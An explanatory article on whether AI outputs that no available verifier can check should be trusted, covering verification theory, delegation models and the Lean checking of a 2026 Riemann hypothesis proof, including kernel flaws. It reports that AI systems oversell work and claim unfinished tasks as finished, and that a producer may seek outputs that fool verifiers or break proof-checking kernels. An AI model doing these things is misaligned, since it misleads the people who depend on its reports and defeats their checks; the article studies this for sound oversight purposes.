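# Whether AI systems should be trusted with tasks no available verifier can check

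## What it means that an output cannot be checked

AI systems produce mathematical proofs, computer programs, research papers and long-range plans, often faster than anyone can examine them. Whoever receives such an output has to decide whether to rely on it. Sometimes this is easy, because a computer or a competent reader can confirm that the work is right. In other cases no available check can settle the matter, because checking would take too long, nobody agrees on what a right answer looks like, or the evidence arrives only after somebody has acted. Whether to trust AI with such tasks is partly a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to find and confirm answers. It is also partly a question about delegation, a problem that predates computers.

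### Terms

Suppose an AI system draws up the timetable for a conference with 200 talks. The organiser wants no speaker in two rooms at the same time, and every talk in a room with the equipment it needs. These requirements are the *specification*, a statement of what a correct output must satisfy that is precise enough to check against. The *verifier* is the person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects the timetable, such as a short script or the organiser checking by hand. The *checking budget* is the time, money, computing power and expert attention available for checking this one output, here perhaps a free afternoon.

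*Soundness* means that a verifier rejects wrong outputs, and *completeness* means that it accepts correct ones. Either property can hold always or with a stated probability. An organiser who approves every conference schedule has perfect completeness but no soundness, while one who rejects every schedule has the reverse. A script that compares all the entries has both. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a conference schedule to illustrate probabilistic soundness. If the organiser checks one of J requirements, chosen uniformly at random, a schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/J. If there are 400 requirements and a single clash, an organiser who checks 100 of them at random has a one in four chance of finding it.

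The verifier in their paper is a person who tires and makes mistakes. The person questions the AI system in rounds, and each passed check adds evidence until the total crosses a threshold and the person accepts the claim. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out. More rounds improve soundness but reduce completeness, because every round is another chance for the AI system to answer badly or for the person to slip. If a round on a true claim goes right 98% of the time, all twenty rounds go right only about 67% of the time.

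Having a second AI system check the output does not remove the difficulty. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and accept flawed ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the AI verifier did little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Three ways in which checking fails

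A check may exist but require more time or money than is available. A mathematician can in principle read any proof line by line, but a long enough proof would take more working years than anyone will spend on it. Better tools help, as they did with the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The same problem can arise in more ordinary work. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

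More effort helps much less where the specification is missing or in dispute. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task "crisp" when experts reliably agree on what counts as success and "fuzzy" when clear criteria are lacking. Fuzziness alone is harmless. People can recognise a picture of a bus even though few could write down what makes it one. Fuzziness becomes a problem when human judgement of the task is also systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to abandon it. Deciding whether an AI system's research idea deserves two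 years of a laboratory's time requires the same sort of judgement.

Sometimes the specification is clear and the check is easy, but the result comes after the decision. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test on a population. Similarly, a plan for running a shop over several months can be judged from the accounts only when those months are over. The delay matters less if the user can undo the decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists both reversibility and verifiability among the properties of a task that bear on delegating it. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it or deleting a database is not. Late results can still improve the next decision, as they did when physicists abandoned the aether. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a case with no such second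 chance, in which a mistaken safety assessment leads developers to deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone finds the mistake.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about supervising AI rests on the idea that checking a piece of work takes less effort than doing it. Complexity theory gives the idea an exact form. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short *certificate*, meaning extra material that makes the answer cheap to check. "Can these 200 talks fit into these rooms without a clash?" belongs to NP, and the certificate is a timetable that works. In the notation of Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, a problem L is in NP if there are a polynomial-time algorithm V and a polynomial q such that

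x ∈ L ⇔ there is a w with |w| ≤ q(|x|) and V(x, w) = 1.

Here x is the input, w is the certificate, and the bars denote length. "Polynomial-time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is what theorists usually mean by "quickly". P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. If P and NP differ, some answers that can be confirmed quickly can't be found quickly. Nobody had proved that they differ by 24 November 2026, when the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson said he was 96% confident that they do. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI proof of an algebraic analogue, VP≠VNP, the day before.

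Even a proof of P≠NP would have little bearing on supervision in general, because NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. A "no" answer can be harder to check. For example, nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works in general for showing that no clash-free timetable exists.

Wei applies the idea to machine learning with his "verifier's law", which holds that AI is easy to train on a task in proportion to how verifiable the task is. Training is easier when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and the checker can rank solutions from worse to better. Sudoku, for example, is slow to solve but trivial to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to verify as to do. Preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases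 makes later checks nearly effortless. Wei also says that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, but critics of the general claim would object here. A layperson can see that the pages load but can't establish by clicking around that the site doesn't leak its users' passwords.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used a simple example to dispute the general claim that checking an output is easier than producing it. Writing a computer program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running, is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so verification is impossible in general.

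Wentworth's critics replied that a user does not have to judge every possible program. If a program is too complicated to assess, the user can reject it and ask for a simpler one, and the simplest halting programs are also easy to verify. A user likewise has good reason not to accept a bare number as the product of two large primes, because recovering the primes from the product is far more work than multiplying them. If the user insists on receiving the factors too, the check is quick.

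This is a good reply as long as users know when they have failed to understand something. Wentworth answered that a producer may be searching, deliberately or in effect, for outputs that fool both the user and the user's verifier, and a user who sees nothing wrong does not ask again. He added that a lack of known examples is weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice them. The other side pointed to software security, where anyone who finds a hole can prove it by breaking in. A second AI system could therefore look for holes and report them in a form that people can confirm. This works well for the holes it finds, but it does not show that none remain, which is a claim about every possible input and usually what the user wanted to know.

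In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later traced the disagreement to a stronger belief that he attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that checking solutions is generally "easy" in some sense, not just easier than producing them. The difference matters because people have a limited amount of time for checking. If checking takes 1% as long as producing, then checking an AI system's equivalent of a thousand years of human work takes ten years. Rejecting an output that can't be checked and asking again is still sound practical advice, but the user gives up every correct output that nobody can put into checkable form.

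### Four policies

Taken as a general policy, that advice is *refusal*: not using an output, or not assigning the task, unless someone can check the result.

*Decomposition* means splitting a task or argument into parts small enough to check one by one. Tomašev and colleagues combine it with refusal in what they call "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If a sub-task's output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting it until each piece matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. This works only if the splitting eventually ends. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it does in safety research, where one piece may be the question of how relevant an experiment is to the conclusion, and experts disagree about that too. Combining verdicts on the parts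 can also fail. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

*Partial verification* means checking a sample, some properties or some steps of an output and accepting the rest unchecked. Most software testing works this way. The last policy is to accept an output because of the system's *track record*, meaning the results of its earlier outputs that somebody could check. Tomašev and colleagues think work such as open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. But a track record supports trust only as far as the new task resembles the earlier ones. If Wei is right about training, AI systems will build their best records on tasks that are easy to check, and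 those records are poor evidence of how the systems will do on tasks that nobody can check.

### When an output is worth using

Suppose a correct output is worth 1 unit to the user, 10% of outputs are wrong, and each wrong output the user relies on does L units of harm. If the user relies on every output without checking it, the average net benefit per output is 0.9 − 0.1L, which is positive only if L is less than 9.

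If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a check that passes all correct outputs and catches 80% of wrong ones will pass 900 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones. About 2.2% of the outputs that pass (20/920) are therefore wrong. If using a correct output gains 1 and using a wrong one loses L, the average return is 0.9 − 0.02L, so using the outputs that pass is worthwhile if L is less than 45. In general, with error rate e and detection rate c, L must be less than (1 − e) / (e(1 − c)).

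The ceiling of 45 assumes that the check is free. If checking costs 0.1 per output, the ceiling drops to 40. The cost also creates a floor. The check saves an average of 0.08L per output, so the user does better to skip it when an error costs less than 1.25. Between 1.25 and 40, the user should check and use the outputs that pass, and above 40 the user should refuse the outputs. Imperfect completeness also lowers the ceiling. A free check that rejected a tenth of the correct outputs would lower it from 45 to 40.5.

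A 2.2% risk compounds when work is split into many parts. If a project has fifty parts that have each passed this check, and their errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is about one in three.

The 80% detection rate is the weak number in this calculation. It is an average over past errors, typically ones that people made by accident, and it holds for new errors only if they resemble the old. Bowkis and colleagues explain why an AI system's errors may not. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that remain cluster among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose the check catches only 20% of such errors. A passed output is then wrong about 8% of the time, and the ceiling falls from 45 to 11.25. A user who still assumes a ceiling of 45, and who accepts outputs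 where an error means a loss of 30, expects to gain 0.3 on each but loses 1.5.

An error rate measured on checkable tasks is probably too low for tasks that cannot be checked. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI systems oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. He wrote that this happens mostly on large or difficult tasks and on those that a program cannot easily check.

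A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of wrong outputs would together let through 4% and raise the ceiling to 225, but if both miss the same errors, the ceiling stays at 45. Such *correlated errors*, which the producer and checker tend to make together, are likely when both are AI systems with the same training data or weights.

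Random checks can solve this problem for some tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of false acceptance that holds whatever strategy the AI system follows. In the timetable case, the limit holds because the organiser draws at random what to check, so the chance of finding a clash is the same wherever it is. But someone has to find such a check for each kind of task and estimate how often people carry it out wrongly.

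### How people decide whether to check

People at work rarely do this arithmetic on their employer's behalf. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. The chance of success is

p = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w,

where d is the probability of delegating, s is the effort the worker puts into checking, and p_w and p_a are the chances that the worker and the AI system succeed alone. The function φ(s) gives the chance that effort s exposes an AI error, after which the worker redoes the task. For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with d, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny change in skill can tip a worker from one to the other.

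Huang and colleagues use illustrative numbers to show how checking can disappear without anyone being foolish. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and it bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. For a worker who is bad at spotting errors and would need 2 units of effort to do the task, delegating without checking lowers expected results by 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 but saves 2 in effort, a net gain of 0.6. The institution loses 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 in expected results and saves only 0.6 from its share of the effort, so it is worse off by 2. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation.

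In their model, a better AI system can make matters worse because more workers with weak checking skills then find it attractive to delegate without checking. A modest gain in checking skill can also do harm by leading people who used to do the work themselves to delegate before they can check well enough. Tight time limits add to the problem because they leave too little time for careful checking.

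Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician from a chest X-ray dataset. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases, the AI system alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with AI in 39.5%. Using AI reduced the clinician's time per case by about a third. By the model's estimate, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI system's errors, far below 80%. However, the drop from 44.7% to 39.5% is only two cases, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's parameters, not as a test of the model.

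One possible remedy is to pay workers for the checking itself, where the institution can observe it. In the model, this makes more workers check and leaves fewer situations in which AI lowers the quality of their work, though the size of the effect depends on how good the worker is at finding errors.

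## Machine-checking the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann put forward the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros determine how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. The hypothesis is that all the zeros have real part 1/2, except the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Thousands of published results assume that this is true, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof.

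On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the corresponding statement about primes in arithmetic progressions. He released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, without an accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code. The release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which gave sceptics an obvious reason for doubt. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so he could not answer them by explaining the proof from beginning to end.

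Nobody knows how long a proper written version would be. In his announcement, Alpöge mentioned a text of more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he withdrew the figure, saying it had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his explanation that he could not produce anything readable, so he had tried to make the text as long as possible. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reports in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (自由時報, 2026) that Alpöge had not invented the pages out of nothing, but that such padded text was never fit to serve as a proof. Both figures reflect how much text Claude wrote, which has little to do with how much the argument needs.

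Shorter accounts soon appeared. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses and proves none of them outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A Google employee then posted a 43-page version written with Google's Gemini. As of 30 November, no mathematician had read it through (Lausson, 2026, *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages*). So for the first ten days, anyone who wanted to know whether the proof was right had to rely on the code.

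### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is software for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. Lean is the proof assistant mathematicians use most. Its library, Mathlib, has more than 700 contributors and nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite.

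In Lean every statement is a *type*, which determines what expressions fit it, and a proof of the statement is an expression that fits. Here is a complete proof in three lines:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (h₁ : P → Q) (h₂ : Q → R) : P → R := by
  intro p
  exact h₂ (h₁ p)
```

The first line states that P implies R, where P, Q and R are any three propositions. It takes as given h₁, a proof that P implies Q, and h₂, a proof that Q implies R. The second line assumes that P is true and names its proof p. The third line applies h₁ to p, which gives a proof of Q, and then applies h₂ to that proof, which gives a proof of R.

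Lean turns the second and third lines into a single expression, roughly "take p and return h₂ (h₁ p)", and passes it to the *kernel*, the small program that checks whether each step is valid. Working from the inside out, the kernel confirms that p is a proof of P, that h₁ turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and that h₂ turns that into a proof of R. The result matches the claim, so the kernel accepts the theorem and later proofs can cite it. If the expression had been h₁ (h₂ p) instead, the kernel would have stopped at h₂ p, because h₂ needs a proof of Q and p is a proof of P.

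A proof of the Riemann hypothesis repeats the same kind of step an enormous number of times. The kernel can check each step without any information about what prime numbers are for or where the expression came from. If the kernel is sound, neither an author who misunderstood the argument nor an AI system that guessed can get an invalid proof accepted. The Lean code is therefore a certificate, although it took months to find.

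This is also decomposition, but here the splitting ends, because each piece applies one of a fixed set of rules. There would still be too many pieces for a human to check reliably. One of the programs that examined Alpöge's proof went through 1,468,418 declarations (named definitions, theorems and the like). If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that the checker missed, the chance of no missed errors would be only about 23%. A kernel applies the same rules every time, so a correct kernel gets every declaration right. The number of declarations therefore hardly matters, and the main doubt is whether the kernel itself is correct.

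Formal proof used to be impractical because it took so much labour to write. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An AI system wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected it to take several years, according to SiliconANGLE.

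### Four questions about the code

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a guide to such claims, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He listed four things to establish about any Lean code, particularly code written by an AI system: that the formal statement matches the intended one, that the code compiles, that it proves the statement in question, and that it does not exploit a flaw in the kernel. The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib addressed these points one by one in a joint statement from the two communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and declared full confidence in the proof.

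The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people intend. Buzzard gives a short formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it ranges over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the statement without warning. A false misstatement like this does little damage, because a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it. Misstatements that are true and much easier to prove than the real theorem are more dangerous.

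For the Riemann hypothesis the formal statement is short. Written in ordinary notation it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then Re(s) = 1/2.

Here ζ is the zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. Natural numbers start at 0 in this formula too, so −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are the trivial zeros. The formula includes the condition s ≠ 1 because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

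Alpöge and Claude did not write this statement. It was already in Mathlib, where Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier. The same project used the formal theory of these functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a known result that a badly wrong definition would probably have blocked. Experts in Lean and in number theory had also read the definitions. Maier mentions a further piece of evidence. Somebody combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality,

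σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n for every n > 5040,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Mathematicians have long known that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Since the inequality involves no complex numbers and no zeta function, it is much harder to misstate, and its derivation would probably have failed if the formal Riemann hypothesis had meant something weaker.

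Compiling code means running it through Lean, which converts each file into expressions and submits them to the kernel. This can take more computing power than a professional has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat formalization, he put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the work compiled there. Using Anthropic's machine to check Anthropic's work would be awkward if nobody else had been able to repeat the test.

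Many people were able to check the Riemann proof by machine. On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules without an error. His results are in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Dozens of others reported the same outcome within a day. The check still took a lot of computing. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives a time of 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

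Code that compiles may still prove the wrong theorem. If the 17 million lines had replaced the zeta function with one that has no nontrivial zeros, the final theorem would have kept its name but would not have been the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a "challenge" file that uses only Mathlib and states the five headline results (the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems) with their proofs left blank. Two separate tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorems match those statements exactly. Sutherland also found that the Mathlib files used in the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

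An author can cheat more simply by adding an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone who declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and for all five theorems Sutherland's list contained only the three standard ones: a rule that logically equivalent statements are equal, a form of the axiom of choice, and a rule for counting related objects as the same.

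Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that on the day Alpöge's proof appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Months of expert reading had not settled whether Masullo's readable draft was right, while the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof in a day even though nobody could read it.

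### Flaws in the kernel

All of this assumes that the kernel is sound, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel turned out to have a flaw that had let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use the flaw to make the kernel accept any statement, including a contradiction. The developers fixed the flaw and promised more testing and more independent checkers.

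A second checker would have caught the simplest version of this, since nanoda, a kernel written separately in Rust, did not share the flaw. But Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the problem, showed that one proof could exploit both Lean's flaw and an unrelated flaw in nanoda. The previous section's arithmetic for two independent checks does not cover this case, because somebody can build a proof to defeat both programs even when their faults are entirely different.

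In September the developers closed three more holes, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), all three needed a deliberately constructed input and could not arise from ordinary source code. One of the holes was also in Nanoda, so two programs by different authors had the same error.

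These flaws matter more for AI-generated proofs than for human ones. A mathematician's honest mistake is very unlikely to break the kernel. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted is, in effect, searching for anything the kernel accepts, and OpenAI's models have found inputs that break it when asked to. Nobody found any sign of such an input in the Riemann proof, but one kernel's approval would still have left reasonable doubt. Maier points out that some of the proof's code skips Lean's usual front-end checks, so the kernel was the only safeguard for those parts. The original also compiles under Lean 4.33.1, which is from the series before the one that carried the September repairs.

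The community therefore used several kernels to check an *export* of the proof, a file containing only the finished expressions. The Lean source is a program that runs when it compiles, so it might in principle interfere with the software that checks it, whereas the export is inert data. Sutherland's copy is 61.6 gigabytes, and dozens of people who compiled the code produced the same file. Nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. A third independent checker, lean4lean, went through the compiled modules one at a time and accepted all of them, though five exceeded its default step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised the limit.

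Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, also each come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that the checker cannot accept a false proof. These formal proofs cover every input, so they address the worry about flaws far better than more testing would. They don't cover the compiler and hardware that run the checker. One of the September flaws was at that level, in the memory management of Lean's runtime, the supporting software on which Lean programs run.

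Some checks gave no answer. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, which made them incomplete but not unsound. A newer con-leche accepted the proof. The official kernel was slow. The joint statement of 21 November lists it among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier reported that its runs on the full export were still unfinished the next morning. By then the kernel had replayed and accepted every module separately, so the unfinished runs were a second check by a different route.

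A much shorter proof soon made that delay unimportant. According to Jay, volunteers had found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code, and that most of the rest builds known theory that Mathlib lacked. Automatically deleting the unused parts would have shortened the code by at most about 8%. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines with the same five theorem statements. With Mathlib already prepared, an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build it in one to two hours. Rubinstein ran the strictest version of Comparator on it, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it, including the official one.

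The simpler version arrived in five days, which supports the advice of Wentworth's critics to ask for something simpler. The rewrite came from the same company and model family as the original. That would be a serious weakness in most kinds of review, but it doesn't matter when a sound kernel checks the new proof, because it has to pass on its own.

### What is left to trust

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean what people take it to mean. For the Riemann proof, it excludes Alpöge, Claude, Anthropic and nearly all of the 17 million lines.

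Accepting the proof still requires trusting the formal statement and Mathlib's definitions of the terms in it, which people have to read. It also requires trusting Lean's logic. Benjamin Werner showed in a 1997 paper, cited by Hales, that a version of the type theory behind Lean can be translated into standard set theory with some additional assumptions about very large infinite sets. If the type theory contained a contradiction, no Lean proof, including this one, would establish its result. The checkers, the compilers that built them and the processors that ran them must be trusted too. Their variety helps, because an accidental fault would have to affect programs written in different languages and run on different people's machines, and make each one wrongly accept the proof.

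Few people will run these checks, and the rest will rely on reports of the results. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran theirs with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, the company whose proof was being checked. Given the habit of claiming unfinished work as finished that Greenblatt described at Redwood Research, the agent's report alone would be weak evidence. But Sutherland published logs and digital fingerprints of the files, Rubinstein published his scripts, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on the export. Dozens of people repeating the same test would soon expose a false report.

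Together, these are about the strongest grounds anyone can have for believing a result that nobody has fully understood. Sutherland put the chance that anything was fishy at "approximately zero", in a remark to *Scientific American* that Maier quotes. That confidence applies to the five formal statements, not to a prose version later derived from the code. In a paper that Torres describes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof. The 43 pages written with Gemini are fully exposed to it, because the kernel checked only the code and nobody had checked whether the pages follow it.

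The Clay Institute's prize has further requirements that a kernel's check cannot meet. According to 自由時報, a solution must have been in print in a qualifying publication for at least two years and have won general acceptance among mathematicians.

### When the statement itself is long

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement takes only a line or two and rests on definitions that many people had already used. A machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, announced by the company Axiom, is much harder to interpret. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups, and its formal statement has to define every group on the list.

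The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, and Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions among them. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

That is better evidence than it may sound, but it only rules out definitions that leave groups off the list. If a definition left out one of the sporadic groups, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would reject every attempt to prove it. If a definition were too loose and let in groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be easier to prove and the kernel would accept the proof. Someone therefore has to read the 5,600 lines to look for definitions that are too loose. This is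 tedious but feasible, and far less work than reading the proof.

Other statements are even longer. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. Among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, Buzzard found about 38 whose accompanying Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

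The difficulty with quantum Yang–Mills theory goes beyond length. Physicists use the theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and for decades nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that it is. A kernel can confirm that an object satisfies a list of formal conditions, but only people who know the field can decide whether such an object deserves to be called a quantum Yang–Mills theory. A committee of five outside experts accepted the result in November. Its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), also objected that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit, which Lean cannot check. Readers can find out what Alpöge proved by looking up one definition in Mathlib and tracing the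 definitions it depends on, but most will have to rely on the five experts for Yang–Mills.

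## Publishing proofs that are only partly checked

In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the cannonball pyramid, which fills about 74% of it. They reduced the problem to a single ball and its neighbours, and showed that any counterexample would correspond to a narrow kind of graph (a network of points and lines). One program listed every such graph, another ruled them out one at a time, and a third established the inequalities the argument needed. Hales wrote more than 50,000 lines of code for the proof, and Ferguson did many of the calculations separately with 137,000 lines of his own.

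Twelve referees took on the review of the Kepler conjecture proof. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) reports that the review dragged on for years, until the referees became exhausted and quit. Most of the checking took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes the journal editors' account. The reviewers had tested particular assertions and found them "essentially correct in every case tested", which gave them strong confidence in the approach, but the proof was too intricate for people to check every step reliably. *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published it in full in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification. At about the same time, the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, announced that its editors would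 examine the safeguards against error in a computer-assisted proof, without necessarily checking the code line by line.

Checking only a sample of a proof's steps can miss many errors. If 1% of the steps are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no error. So 300 clean checks are good evidence that fewer than 1% of the steps are wrong, but a proof of 10,000 steps could still contain dozens of mistakes.

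Frustrated with the delay, Hales had announced in January 2003 that he would bypass the referees by producing a formal proof. This took until 2014 and about 20 work-years. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The most serious fault was in a part of the proof called the main estimate, where the original argument had not fully justified treating certain regions as simple polygons. The repair took about a dozen pages.

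None of the errors was fatal. The referees had been right about the theorem and the general approach, although their checks had missed a real gap. But the formal proof did not certify the 1998 text, because the team had switched to a simpler way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. Hales and colleagues say they therefore cannot vouch for the original proof or its code. Although the conjecture is now about as secure as any theorem in mathematics, nobody ever completely checked the proof that the journal printed.

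### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an internal AI model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, reports that each result used, on average, computing equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If one expert needed two weeks to read each manuscript carefully, reading them all would take about 28 years.

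Some manuscripts came with Lean code, but sources disagree about how many. On Xena, Kevin Buzzard says around 45% did, but he also gives a count of 290, which would be 40%. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a paper sharply critical of the release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) give the number of machine-verified papers as 162. The counts may come from different dates, since OpenAI said it would add formalizations as it obtained them, or they may use different definitions of "verified".

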